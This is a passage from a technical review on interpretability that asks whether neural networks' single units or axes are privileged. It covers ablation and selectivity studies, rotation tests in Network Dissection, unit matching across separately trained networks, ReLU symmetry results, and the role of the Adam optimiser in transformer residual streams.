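Their main network was a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With ordinary training, it got 51.57% of test images right and had an average selectivity of 0.35. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, dropping only under stronger penalties. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, removing about 60% of the selectivity had no effect on accuracy, and removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two points.

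A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. At 0.22 the ratio is about 1.6, and at 0.12 it is about 1.3. So even before the penalty, the typical unit was far from responding to only one class.

The penalty could shift selectivity from single units into combinations of them instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. The highest value they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, though, this value hardly changed, and some of the selectivity there may well have moved.

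Even the smallest reward for class selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest lowered it to about 25%. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

This doesn't contradict the ablation results. A network can learn to recognise waterfalls without a very selective unit, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues tested did learn one, and it got much worse at recognising waterfalls when that unit was removed. Penalising class selectivity also differs from penalising units for detecting concepts. A unit might fire only on grass, which often appears in photographs of half the classes. If it averages 10 on those classes and 0 on the rest, its class selectivity is only about 0.33, slightly less than the ResNet18 average. A network could therefore have low class selectivity and still contain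 many units with accurate concept labels.

### Do learned directions matter more?

Labels on learned directions, like labels on single units, may be unreliable guides to what a network uses. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight such directions in an aircraft classifier. They came from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions such that only a few are needed to rebuild each activation. Suppressing one of the eight in a small region of an image lowered the score for the correct aircraft by 0.007 on average, and suppressing it everywhere lowered the score by 0.098. Suppressing random directions from the same set had almost no effect, so the chosen ones did contribute to the score, but suppressing any one of them never changed the network's answer.

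The test compared these directions with random ones, not with the classifier's own units, so it can't show whether directions or units matter more. It does show that a direction, like a unit, can mark a relevant part of the image even when the network doesn't depend much on that direction.

In vision transformers, strong responses are also a poor guide to which units the network relies on. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares ways of choosing which neurons to remove. In four tests, removing neurons chosen by their activation lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points, while removing neurons chosen jointly across layers lowered it by 2.4 to 26.5 points. Most concept labels describe when a unit fires, so they may also be a poor guide to which units the network relies on.

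### What a label can be used for

A label is useful for choosing which units to test. Zhou and colleagues used a unit's matches with Broden's concepts to predict which of the 365 scene classes would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. They fitted the prediction on three trained copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others. It was right for 38.67% of the units, slightly better than predictions based on how each unit responds to the scene classes themselves. That is far better than guessing but still wrong for most units, so a researcher has to remove a unit to find out what the network uses it for.

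Labels can also help with a rough audit of a network. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background. The network became worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which suggests that it identifies these partly by the writing on them. An auditor might want to know this, because the network could fail to recognize an ambulance without writing.

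Bau and colleagues used labels to examine an adversarial attack, which changes an image too slightly for people to notice but makes a network misclassify it. The attack made their VGG-16 classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened the responses of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose responses changed most were those most important to the original class and the target class.

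An audit of this kind can show that a network uses a concept, but it can't rule out that the network uses others it didn't find. In the conv3 layer on the MIT CSAIL page, 283 of the 384 units have no label above the threshold, and a concept without its own unit could still be present in a combination. This caution also applies to directions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats single neurons, weighted combinations and sparse autoencoder features all as units whose explanations need the same checks.

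We also can't safely claim that a concept is stored only in the labelled unit. Bau and colleagues tested this more directly in networks that generate images, where they could remove units and measure what disappeared. In a network that generates kitchens, one unit's response predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture will have a large window, but the network often generates large windows when the unit is inactive. In a network that generates churches, they removed the 20 units in one layer that matched trees best. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, so nearly half remained.

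## Are a network's own axes special among all directions?

A weighted combination of units can be the best detector for a concept even when single units detect it far better than random directions do. Suppose the best unit in a layer has an IoU of 0.20 with dogs, the best combination has 0.40, and the best of 256 random directions has 0.02. The unit's IoU is still ten times that of the best random direction, and something in the network or its training must account for that gap. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec can't detect the gap, because it compares units only with combinations whose weights are fitted to each concept.

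Calling a network's axes special can mean that they match concepts better than random directions do, that separately trained networks learn the same axes, or that no other set of axes would match concepts better. These claims need different evidence, and a network's axes could match concepts better than random directions do without being the best set.

A random direction combines nearly all of a layer's units. If the layer has 256 units and the direction has length 1, a typical weight is about 0.06 in size, and the largest is usually only about 0.2.

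### Random directions judged by eye

The evidence against special axes goes back to 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues asked whether pictures that strongly excite one unit have more in common than pictures that strongly excite a random mixture of units. For unit i, they searched a set of images that the network had not trained on for those with the largest value of

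⟨φ(x), e_i⟩,

where φ(x) is the layer's list of responses to image x, and e_i is the list of weights that picks out unit i alone. The angle brackets stand for a weighted sum, so this is just the unit's own response. They then replaced e_i with a list of random weights and searched again.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a layer's activation space. On handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a diagonal stroke. The images that scored highest along random directions looked just as uniform, sharing features such as a loop at the lower left or a round stroke at the top. On AlexNet, with ImageNet's validation photographs, units and random directions again both gave sets that looked meaningful. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a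 layer, and that the meaning seems to lie in the space as a whole.

They also pointed to word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Directions in that space capture relations between words, but the vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. The comparison with image networks is imperfect because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which could lead training to use the units' axes differently from other directions.

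The test is limited because Szegedy and colleagues judged similarity by eye, using only the few top images in each ranking. They acknowledged that this doesn't explain how the layer responds to all other images.

### Rotating AlexNet's conv5

In 2017, Bau and colleagues treated this conclusion as the default assumption and tested it by counting the concepts that had a detector before and after swapping a layer's axes for random ones. If concepts lie along most directions, the swap should change which concepts have a detector but not how many. If training lines concepts up with units, the number should fall.

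"Network Dissection" used conv5 in an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. It counted unique detectors, meaning the different Broden concepts that are the best label for at least one axis, with an IoU above 0.04. Nine units whose best label is grass would count as one unique detector.

To choose the new axes, the researchers filled a 256 by 256 grid with random numbers from a bell curve, then adjusted the columns one by one so that each had length 1 and was at right angles to the others. The resulting matrix Q describes a rotation, and this procedure makes every rotation equally likely. Multiplying the 256 responses at one position by Q gives 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. Since the rotated layer also has 256 axes, both sets have the same number of chances to match a concept.

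The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If concepts lay along most directions, the two counts should have been about equal.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer partially. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns within 128 separate planes, and the matrix Q^α multiplies the angle of each turn by α, so α = 0 leaves the units unchanged and α = 1 gives the full rotation. For a random Q, the average cosine similarity between a unit and its rotated version is about 0.94 at α = 0.2, 0.76 at 0.4, 0.50 at 0.6, 0.23 at 0.8 and zero at 1. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased, which fits the idea that concepts are concentrated near the units' axes.

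None of this affects what the network can recognise. For example, a hypothetical layer might have one unit for dogs and one for grass. Rotating its axes by 45 degrees gives two new axes. The first is 0.71 times the sum of the two responses, and the second is 0.71 times their difference (grass minus dog).

| Picture | Dog unit | Grass unit | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a carpet | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
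| Empty lawn | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Dog on a lawn | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No threshold on either new axis separates the pictures with dogs from those without. On axis 1, a dog on a carpet gets the same response as an empty lawn, and on axis 2, a dog on a lawn gets the same response as an empty room. But 0.71 times axis 1 minus 0.71 times axis 2 reproduces the dog unit's responses exactly. Both concepts can still be recovered from the layer with weighted sums.

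If f(x) is conv5's output for an image x, g is the rest of the network, and Q is a rotation, then the rotated output is r = Qf(x). Multiplying r by Qᵀ, the reverse rotation, restores f(x), so a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives the same answer as the original for every image. This follows from the algebra for any network and any rotation, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

A network can learn to use the rotated responses without someone building in the reverse rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested this with an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They froze the layers up to pool5 and retrained the rest from fresh weights, once with pool5 unchanged and once with pool5 randomly rotated. The original network had an accuracy of 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.9% without the rotation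 and 51.7% with it. The layer after pool5 begins by taking weighted sums, so it can learn weights that undo the rotation. The later layers therefore don't need one concept per axis, so the alignment must come from how the network computes its responses or how it learned them.

### How much weight the 80% can bear

Because a single random rotation might have been unrepresentative, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet's objects. The number of unique detectors dropped in both. It dropped more in the scene network, which they attribute to that network having more detectors to begin with.

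The 80% figure is based on how many concepts pass a cut-off, so it doesn't measure how much the overlap fell. If every unit had an IoU of 0.05 and a rotation lowered every score to 0.035, all the detectors would disappear although the overlap had fallen by less than a third. Many of the labelled units in AlexNet-sized networks, such as the grass units, score only a little above the cut-off of 0.04, so a moderate loss of overlap could remove a large share of them. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other. The size of the drop after a rotation could still depend on the cut-off.

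The number of different concepts matters as well as the number of labelled axes. If a rotated layer had as many labelled axes as before, but most of them matched the same few colours and textures, the number of unique detectors would fall sharply even though the typical axis was no harder to label.

About a fifth of the detectors also remained. A random mixture of 256 units will occasionally match a concept in Broden well enough to be labeled, and a researcher who found such a direction first might mistake it for a unit.

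### Why the two tests disagree

Szegedy's and Bau's groups reached opposite conclusions about random directions mainly because Szegedy's group looked at the images that activated each direction most strongly, while Bau's group scored each direction over the whole Broden dataset.

The images that produce a direction's strongest responses can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose exactly one unit in a layer fires for each picture, with a strength from 0 to 100, and a random direction has a weight of 0.18 on the dog unit, 0.16 on the wheel unit and less on all the others. A wheel can't bring the response above 16, so every picture above that level contains a dog. If the collection has ten such pictures, the top ten are all dogs. Lower down, a dog picture in which the dog unit responds at 50 gets a 9, while a wheel picture in which the wheel unit responds at 60 gets a 9.6. The direction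 therefore looks like a dog detector if we check only the top pictures, even though it is a poor one over the whole collection.

Zhou and colleagues found something like this in the real network. For five concepts, they compared the best unit in conv5 with the best axis of the randomly rotated layer, using both the IoU and the image patches that most excited each. For most concepts, the unit was better by both tests. But for heads, the patches that most excited the rotated axis looked highly consistent, even though its IoU was lower than the unit's. Someone judging only by eye could have concluded that the rotated axis was as good a head detector as the unit.

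That example shows that Szegedy and colleagues were right that the images that activate a random direction most strongly can look coherent, but also that those images are a poor guide to the direction's other responses. The same was true of the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues studied. Coherent images therefore don't show that units and random directions are equally good detectors, and the counts suggest that they aren't.

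Some of the disagreement could also come from studying different layers. Szegedy and colleagues make their claim about a network's high layers, while Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer. Differences in training images are a less likely cause, because Zhou and colleagues also found the drop in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

So in AlexNet's conv5, units match Broden's concepts better than random axes do. The rotation test can only count concepts that Broden includes, however.

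### Do separately trained networks learn the same units?

We can test this without labels by training the same design twice from different starting weights and comparing the two networks. If the axes were arbitrary, the networks might still learn the same space, but one network's units would be mixtures of the other's. If individual units closely matched across the networks, the axes would be at least partly predictable from the design and the training data.

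*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) describes three ways to look for such partners. One-to-one matching assigns each unit in one network to a different unit in the other. One-to-many matching predicts a unit in one network from a few units in the other. Many-to-many matching clusters units from both networks, so that a handful in one corresponds to a handful in the other.

If the units of two networks match one to one, the networks have the same axes. If the units match only in clusters, the networks may share a small space, such as one for the poses of a face, but divide it along different axes. The code would then be distributed within each cluster, even though each network kept the clusters separate. Zhou and colleagues cite Li's work for the finding that many units in separately trained networks converge to the same set of representations.

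Li's group needed to measure how well units match. Many popular measures of similarity between networks can't do this because they ignore rotations. They would give a perfect score when comparing AlexNet's conv5 with the randomly rotated version that lost 80% of its detectors. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a measure that changes under rotation but ignores the order in which a network's units are listed.

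It works as follows. Both networks see the same images, and each unit's responses to them form its tuning curve. For every unit i in the first network and unit j in the second, we compute the correlation r_ij between their tuning curves. The score is the largest possible value of

P₁₁r₁₁ + P₁₂r₁₂ + … (summed over all pairs of units),

where P_ij is the share of the matching that goes to the pair i and j. Every unit within a network must receive an equal total share. When the networks have equally many units, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. When they don't, a unit can divide its share between several partners.

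Without the equal shares, a wide layer would tend to look similar to every network. A simpler measure lets each unit pick its most similar partner, even if several units pick the same one. If networks X and Y have three units each and are uncorrelated with each other, and network Z contains copies of all six units, then X and Y each match Z perfectly under this simpler measure. Under soft matching, only half of each unit's share can go to its copy in Z, so both scores are 0.5.

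Suppose a layer has 256 uncorrelated units, and we match each one to its most correlated unit in a randomly rotated copy of the layer. These best matches would have a correlation of only about 0.18 on average. Real units are often correlated with each other, which would raise this chance level, so for a fair test we have to measure it in the networks in question.

Khosla and Williams found that deep layers of artificial and biological networks preserve the tuning of single units more than expected by chance. They take this as evidence against the view that only the overall geometry of a representation matters.

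Soft matching still requires every unit to have a partner, which can hide real matches among unrelated units. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) therefore allow some units to stay unmatched. In their simulations, one network contained all 100 units of a reference network plus 60 noise units, and another had 100 units, 80 of which matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the first at 0.339 and the second at 0.415, so the network that shared more units was rated less similar. Partial matching reversed the order, with scores of 0.715 and 0.645.

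Kapoor and colleagues then compared two copies of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. Units with a close match in the other copy had similar maximally exciting images (the images that drive a unit most strongly), while those of unmatched units differed. So at least some units recur in both copies, and others seem to appear in only one. Maximally exciting images show only the top of a unit's response range, so correlations over many images are better evidence that two units have the same function.

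By contrast, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports almost no matches between the single neurons or small groups of neurons in two networks, even in layers close to the input or the output. It counts neurons or groups as matching if they represent the same thing within a chosen tolerance. Layers near the output are similar as a whole, but the paper attributes this to their closeness to the output, not to shared internal features.

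These results may conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.5 between two units would be far above chance in the 256-unit example, but one unit would predict only a quarter of the variation in the other. The two units would not match under a strict tolerance, but under soft matching they would be evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary. If this explains the difference, units in separate networks are similar but not interchangeable.

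*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim. It reports that axes are consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. Agreement across architectures and objectives would be stronger evidence than agreement between two copies of ResNet-18, because the copies share nearly everything except their starting weights. The paper also reports that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage, and that they lead to better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

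*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* argues that artificial networks develop units selective for classes such as faces, places and food without any information about how much these classes matter to people. It therefore objects to explaining the shared axes by the classes' importance to people.

Networks can also agree in a weaker sense, by sharing dimensions rather than units. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* describes dimensions that recur in vision networks with different architectures and tasks, and in the human brain. A dimension can be any direction, so two networks could share many dimensions without sharing any units. This supports a shared space, while unit matching tests the stronger claim that the networks' units also lie along the same directions in that space.

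Even if units matched perfectly across networks, that wouldn't show that each unit encodes a single concept. The unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars would still be polysemantic if every network had a copy of it. Unit matching shows that some axes recur, but only labels or ablations can show what those axes are for.

### Can a learned basis beat the network's own?

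Comparing a network's axes with random rotations is a weak test. A rotation of 256 axes has 32,640 adjustable angles (256 × 255 / 2), and choosing them all at random will almost never produce a basis close to one that fits Broden's concepts well. The network's axes could fit the concepts better than every random basis that Zhou and colleagues drew and still be far from the best basis.

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) searches for a better basis without using concept labels. Without labels, a method needs another criterion for a good basis, such as having only a few axes active at any position. The method also estimates a separate boundary on each new axis between a concept and everything else, instead of using one fixed percentage for all axes. It uses labels only afterwards, to name and score the new axes. The learned basis was more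 interpretable than the network's own.

The paper adds that the learned basis must also beat most random ones, since the network's own basis already does. This is an inference from the rotation test that Bau and colleagues ran on AlexNet, so it is less certain for other architectures.

The learned basis may also have had an advantage in the comparison because its axes could suit the concept collection's images better. The method learned these axes from the collection's training images and scored them on its validation images, while the network's units developed on whatever images the network was trained to classify. Wang's clusters had a similar advantage, since they came from pictures of cars alone.

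None of this contradicts the rotation test. Units can lie much closer to concepts than random directions do without matching them exactly, so a learned rotation could still improve the match. It would be useful to know how far the better axes are from the units. If a typical better axis had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with some unit, as at α = 0.2 in Bau's partial rotations, the network's own axes would be nearly right and the labels of single units would need only small corrections. If the similarity were closer to 0.2, the better axes would be broad mixtures of units, and inspecting units one by one would miss most of what those axes reveal.

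No rotation can give every concept its own axis, because the rotated basis still has only 256 axes, all at right angles to each other. Net2Vec's vectors for "bedroom" and "headboard" have a cosine similarity of 0.90, so at most one of them could be an axis of a rotated basis. This is one reason to try dictionaries with more directions than the layer has units.

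## Which design and training choices tie concepts to single units?

AlexNet's conv5 units match Broden's concepts better than random directions do, and the most likely cause is the ReLU, because it acts on each unit separately.

### Why a rotation doesn't pass through a ReLU

The table shows what a ReLU does to four inputs in a layer with two units, and what it does if we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees.

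| Input | After ReLU | Rotated by 45° | Rotated, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |

Without the rotation, the ReLU gives the first two inputs the same output, (1, 0), but keeps the last two distinct. With the rotation, the first two stay distinct and the last two both become (0, 0.71). Later layers cannot separate inputs whose outputs are identical, so they cannot undo the rotation.

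Bau and colleagues rotated conv5's output after the ReLU, so the next layer could recover the original output. Rotating before the ReLU changes what the network computes.

One plausible reason concepts end up on single units is that a ReLU can remove weak evidence for a concept that has its own unit. Suppose a lawn gives a grass response of 10 and, because the grass looks a little like fur, a dog response of 2. Another lawn gives 10 and 0. If each concept has its own unit with a bias of −3, the ReLU removes the false dog response, and both lawns give outputs of 7 for grass and 0 for dog.

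If the two units instead carry 0.71 times the sum of the responses and 0.71 times their difference (grass minus dog), the first lawn gives 8.5 and 5.7, and the second gives 7.1 and 7.1. Biases can make the two lawns look alike only by reducing both units' outputs to zero, which also removes the grass signal. A network that benefits from removing faint false evidence therefore also benefits from putting concepts on single units.

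### Which transformations do pass through

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes of axes a ReLU allows. They looked for invertible matrices A with a matching invertible matrix B such that

ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every x.

If applying an invertible matrix A before an activation function has the same effect as applying a matrix B after it, later layers can compensate for A by undoing B. For a ReLU, the only such matrices A reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. For example, A might turn (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 2x₁). Swapping the values and doubling one of them gives the same result before or after a ReLU, so B equals A. A layer with no activation function allows every invertible matrix, including rotations.

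Similar results hold for other activation functions. A leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, allows the same matrices as a ReLU, and a sigmoid allows only reorderings. Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU's matrices map a finite set of directions onto itself only if every direction in the set lies along a unit's axis.

Researchers tested the theory on a five-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They applied either a random allowed matrix or a random rotation just before one of the ReLUs, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost much less accuracy with the allowed matrix, as the theorem predicts.

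The theorem is about functions rather than concepts, so it holds equally for an untrained network, which has ReLUs but hasn't learned any concepts. Godfrey and colleagues therefore suggest only that the theorem might justify studying single units, and they tested this by rotating trained networks.

### Rotating networks with and without the last ReLU

They repeated Network Dissection's rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which is built from blocks that each add their output to their input and then apply a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function after the addition. In each case, they measured the share of units that matched a Broden concept.

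In the standard ResNet-50, this share fell as the rotation grew, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed level without the ReLU and rose in the ConvNeXt. The ReLU therefore seems to make the units' axes better than random ones in the ResNet-50.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but downloaded the standard one already trained, so the two may differ in their training recipes as well as the ReLU. The ConvNeXt differs from both in much of its design. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer units that matched a concept, whichever axes were used. A rotation therefore had fewer matches to destroy, so a count that stays level after rotation is only weak evidence that these networks don't tie concepts to single units.

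The rise in the ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because if no activation function singles out the axes, they should be as interpretable as random ones, not less. The share of interpretable units also rose with rotation inside the residual blocks of the modified ResNet-50. One possible explanation is that the test counts matching units, not different concepts. Suppose a layer has one very strong direction that matches "sky" and lies on a single unit. A random rotation mixes this direction into nearly all the new axes, and many of them could then be labelled "sky". The share of labelled units would rise even though the layer had no new concept detectors.

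### Changing only the activation function

A better test would change only the activation function. Godfrey and colleagues came close with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, varying the slope of a leaky ReLU, which is the factor it multiplies negative numbers by. Accuracy was 89.4% with a slope of 0.1 but only 41.8% with a slope of 1, which leaves every number unchanged. A network that classifies so badly has probably also learned poorer features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect on the axes.

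*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) avoids this problem by moving the special axes instead of removing them. It describes new activation functions that favour a different set of axes from the units' own. After training, activations clustered around the new axes and not around the units. This is the most direct evidence that the activation function determines which axes are special, but a cluster need not correspond to anything a person could name.

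Having features on particular axes may also help a network do its task. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tested this with 180 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 100 with AlexNet's design and 80 with a smaller one. A term added to the training loss either rewarded or penalised a match between a layer's units and those of a reference network. For every layer, the networks rewarded for matching were more accurate than those penalised for it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

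The experiment measures the match with soft matching, which depends on what the whole layer represents as well as on the tuning of single units. A network pushed away from the reference might therefore do worse because it has lost useful information rather than because its axes have moved. Separating these two explanations would require penalising the match between units while keeping the layer's overall geometry fixed. The experiment also used ordinary activation functions throughout, so it can't show that they cause the effect.

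### Connecting two separately trained networks

If a ReLU allows only reordering and rescaling, separately trained networks might differ in little else. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching, which means connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. They trained pairs of their five-layer network from different starting weights, and each network reached about 91% accuracy. They then froze both networks and trained only a small layer connecting them.

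When the connecting layer could form any weighted sums of units, the stitched network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. So a single unit in one network can supply a large part of what a unit in the other computes. The remaining loss shows that the two networks aren't just reordered copies of each other. This fits the partial matches that Kapoor and colleagues found between two copies of ResNet-18.

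Godfrey and colleagues also compared this with low-rank connecting layers, which compress all the units into a few numbers before expanding them again. The rank-1 connection did much worse, even though in a layer of 256 units it has 511 adjustable numbers, while rescaling has only 256 plus a choice of order. But a rank-1 connection passes on only one number per position, so its poor performance is unsurprising and provides little evidence about units.

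In a vision transformer, stitching by reordering and rescaling caused large losses. The theory predicts this because the stitching came after linear layers with no activation function following them.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why units recur across networks. Suppose two networks solve the same task and, at every layer, the responses of one are weighted sums of the responses of the other, both before and after each ReLU. If this holds for all possible inputs, then by Godfrey's theorem the weighted sums can only reorder and rescale units, so layers that match as wholes would also have to match unit by unit. The paper argues that in minimal networks, whose units have clearly separable functions, this agreement spreads backwards from the output, layer by layer. Real networks usually have more units than they need, and their layers agree only approximately, so their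 units should match less well than in this idealized case.

The early layers can also determine the axes for the rest of the network. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests freezing the same early layers in several networks as an easy way to give them consistent axes. Earlier work had found that a vision network loses little accuracy when random features replace its early layers. The later axes could therefore be consistent across networks but depend on an arbitrary starting point, so their consistency alone wouldn't mean that they align with human concepts.

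### Special axes without an activation function

The ReLU can't be the only cause, because special axes also appear where no activation function acts on them. The clearest evidence comes from language models. Each layer of a transformer uses weighted sums to read from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and to add its results back. We could rotate this list, adjust the weights to match and get the same outputs, so its axes should be arbitrary.

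A few units in large language models have values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why, using a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 units. A typical layer had 20 to 60 units with values above 6 or below −6. Such large values would be unexpected if strong features lay along random directions, because each unit would carry only about 3% of a feature (1/√1280).

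Kurtosis is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest, and measuring it avoids relying on one cut-off. Responses along random directions should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was almost exactly 3 along randomly rotated axes but much higher along the model's own axes.

They then tested possible causes one at a time. Layer normalisation, which rescales the list before each layer reads it, treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values. Computers also lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, but the resulting rounding errors are an unlikely cause, because rotating a trained model hardly changed its performance.

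The researchers also built fixed random rotations into the model before training. One version used the same rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. Its extreme values disappeared from the stream but reappeared on the axes in which the layers computed. Another version used a different rotation for every read and write, and the extreme values nearly vanished. Both versions performed as well as the original, so the model didn't need special axes to work well.

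Elhage and colleagues considered Adam, the method that adjusts the weights during training, the most likely remaining cause. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with that weight. Adam also divides each weight's change by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves them in a ratio of 3 to 1, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, it becomes (3.16, 0), and Adam's first step follows the gradient exactly. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

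The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a thought experiment in which we rotate a network's weights, train it and rotate them back. Plain gradient descent produces the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively because they didn't train a model without it. Later experiments support their explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that almost eliminates the extreme values by rotating the gradients before computing its running estimates. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing networks, cites earlier work in which models trained with Adam reached a kurtosis more than 100 above that of a bell curve, while models trained with plain gradient descent had far lower kurtosis.

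These experiments change little besides the optimiser, so they are good evidence that Adam causes the extreme values. But an extreme value on a unit doesn't show that the unit alone encodes a concept. The value could be an accident of training with no meaning to a person, and the models with independent rotations worked without such values.

### Do the residual stream's axes carry any meaning?

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether these axes also carry information. They used 12 language models and adapted the rotation test to compare models with each other. For each unit in one model, they found the most correlated unit in another, using some of 627 sentences, and measured the correlation on the rest. Then they rotated the axes and tried again. They left out the first word-piece of every sentence, because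 its enormous activations inflated the results.

The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 on random ones. The gap is small, but the models' own axes had the higher correlation in every pair of models. They also generally matched labelled properties of language better than random axes did. These properties included whether a sentence is grammatical and how strongly a word relates to the senses. But a rotation fitted to the task did far better than the models' own axes on every comparison.

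Training produces most of this advantage. In five sizes of one model, the gap between own and random axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer could be responsible. Each transformer layer also contains units with their own activation functions, and a position in the residual stream might take on the tuning of a few of these units if they supply most of its input. De Varda and colleagues don't test this.

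De Varda and colleagues also point out that convolutional image networks have axes much closer to the best possible rotation than language models do. The ReLU is one likely reason, since it acts directly on the units that researchers label in AlexNet. The tasks also differ, and de Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more mixing of features.

If both the ReLU and Adam matter, the flat line for Godfrey's modified ResNet-50 is expected, because the network has no ReLU after its last addition and was trained using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. Training the same network with Adam would test whether the optimiser alone can align visual concepts with single units.

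### Penalties, normalisation and width

A sparsity penalty favours single units more explicitly than an optimiser does. Suppose a network must represent a concept by a response vector of length 1. The absolute values of the unit responses add up to 1 if one unit carries the concept, 1.41 if two units share it equally, and 16 if 256 units do. A penalty on this sum therefore pushes the concept onto fewer units. Penalising the sum of squares has no such effect, because that sum is 1 in all three cases.

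A sparsity penalty pushes a network to use few active units, but it doesn't push those units to represent nameable concepts. If cats and cars never appear together in the training images, the network can encode both on one unit and still have only one active unit per image, so the penalty alone won't necessarily remove polysemantic units.

Sparsity may help the later layers as well. De Varda and colleagues fitted weighted sums of units to properties of words and sentences, and found that the weights were more concentrated on a few units than after random rotations. They suggest that this concentration reduces interference between features, but they didn't measure it.

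In the closest experiment on image networks, Leavitt and Morcos rewarded or penalised class selectivity during training. They showed that the training objective can change how selective single units are without a change in architecture.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, doesn't favour one rotation over another. Godfrey and colleagues note that it is sensitive to rescaling, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged but changes the penalty. One of the main limits of their theory is that it leaves out such effects of training.

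Batch normalisation rescales each unit by the average and spread of its own responses. Like the ReLU, it acts on units one by one, which is another reason the units' axes might differ from other directions in activation space. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, might instead favour spreading concepts across units. If one unit carries a concept, the concept vanishes whenever dropout removes that unit, while a concept shared by many units is only slightly weakened. We can't tell from either argument how many concepts will end up in single units.

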